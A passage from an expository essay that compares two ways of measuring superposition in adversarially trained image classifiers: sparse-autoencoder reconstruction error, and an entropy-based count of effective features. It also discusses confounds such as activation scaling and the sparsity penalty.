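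Gorton and Lewis also compared ordinary ResNet18s with versions trained to resist attacks of three sizes. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They write that they have no alternative hypothesis. One possible alternative is that robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also object that Gorton and Lewis did not test for such confounds.

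### Effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, whose measure appeared in connection with adversarial training in toy models, reaches a different result by a different count. The calculation for one layer has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. Add up each feature's activation over 10,000 test images, and divide by the total for all features. This gives the feature's share p_i.
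3. Compute exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.

If four features have equal shares, the effective number of features is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the effective number is 2.6 (my example). Dividing this number by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron, and the paper defines superposition as a value above 1.

To see how adversarial training changes the number of effective features, the researchers trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of increasing size. The number rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In ResNet-18, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep layers. The growth in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers cut the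 network to a quarter of its width.

These results are hard to compare with those of Gorton and Lewis. The rise from 126 to 351 is between clean and attacked images in one network, whereas the effective-feature results come from comparing networks trained in different ways. The two counts also measure different things. If a layer uses 1,000 features equally often, with ten active on each image, the count per image is 10 and the number of effective features is 1,000. An attack that activates 30 features per image, still spread evenly, triples the count per image but leaves the number of effective features unchanged.

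The reconstruction result does compare robust networks with ordinary ones, and it seems to suggest the opposite, that robust networks have less superposition. But it concerns ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, and reconstruction error instead of the spread of activation. Gorton and Lewis also rescaled each network's activations to a standard size before training their autoencoders, while the set-up in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* lists no rescaling and uses the same sparsity penalty for every network. The squared reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, but the penalty grows only in proportion to them. If adversarial training doubled the size of a layer's activations, the penalty would count for half as much relative to the error, and the autoencoder would probably use more features even if the network stored no more than before (own calculation). *Superposition as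 Lossy Compression* recommends comparing its counts only between networks measured under identical settings.

Running both measures on the same ResNet-18s, with activations rescaled the same way, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the autoencoders.
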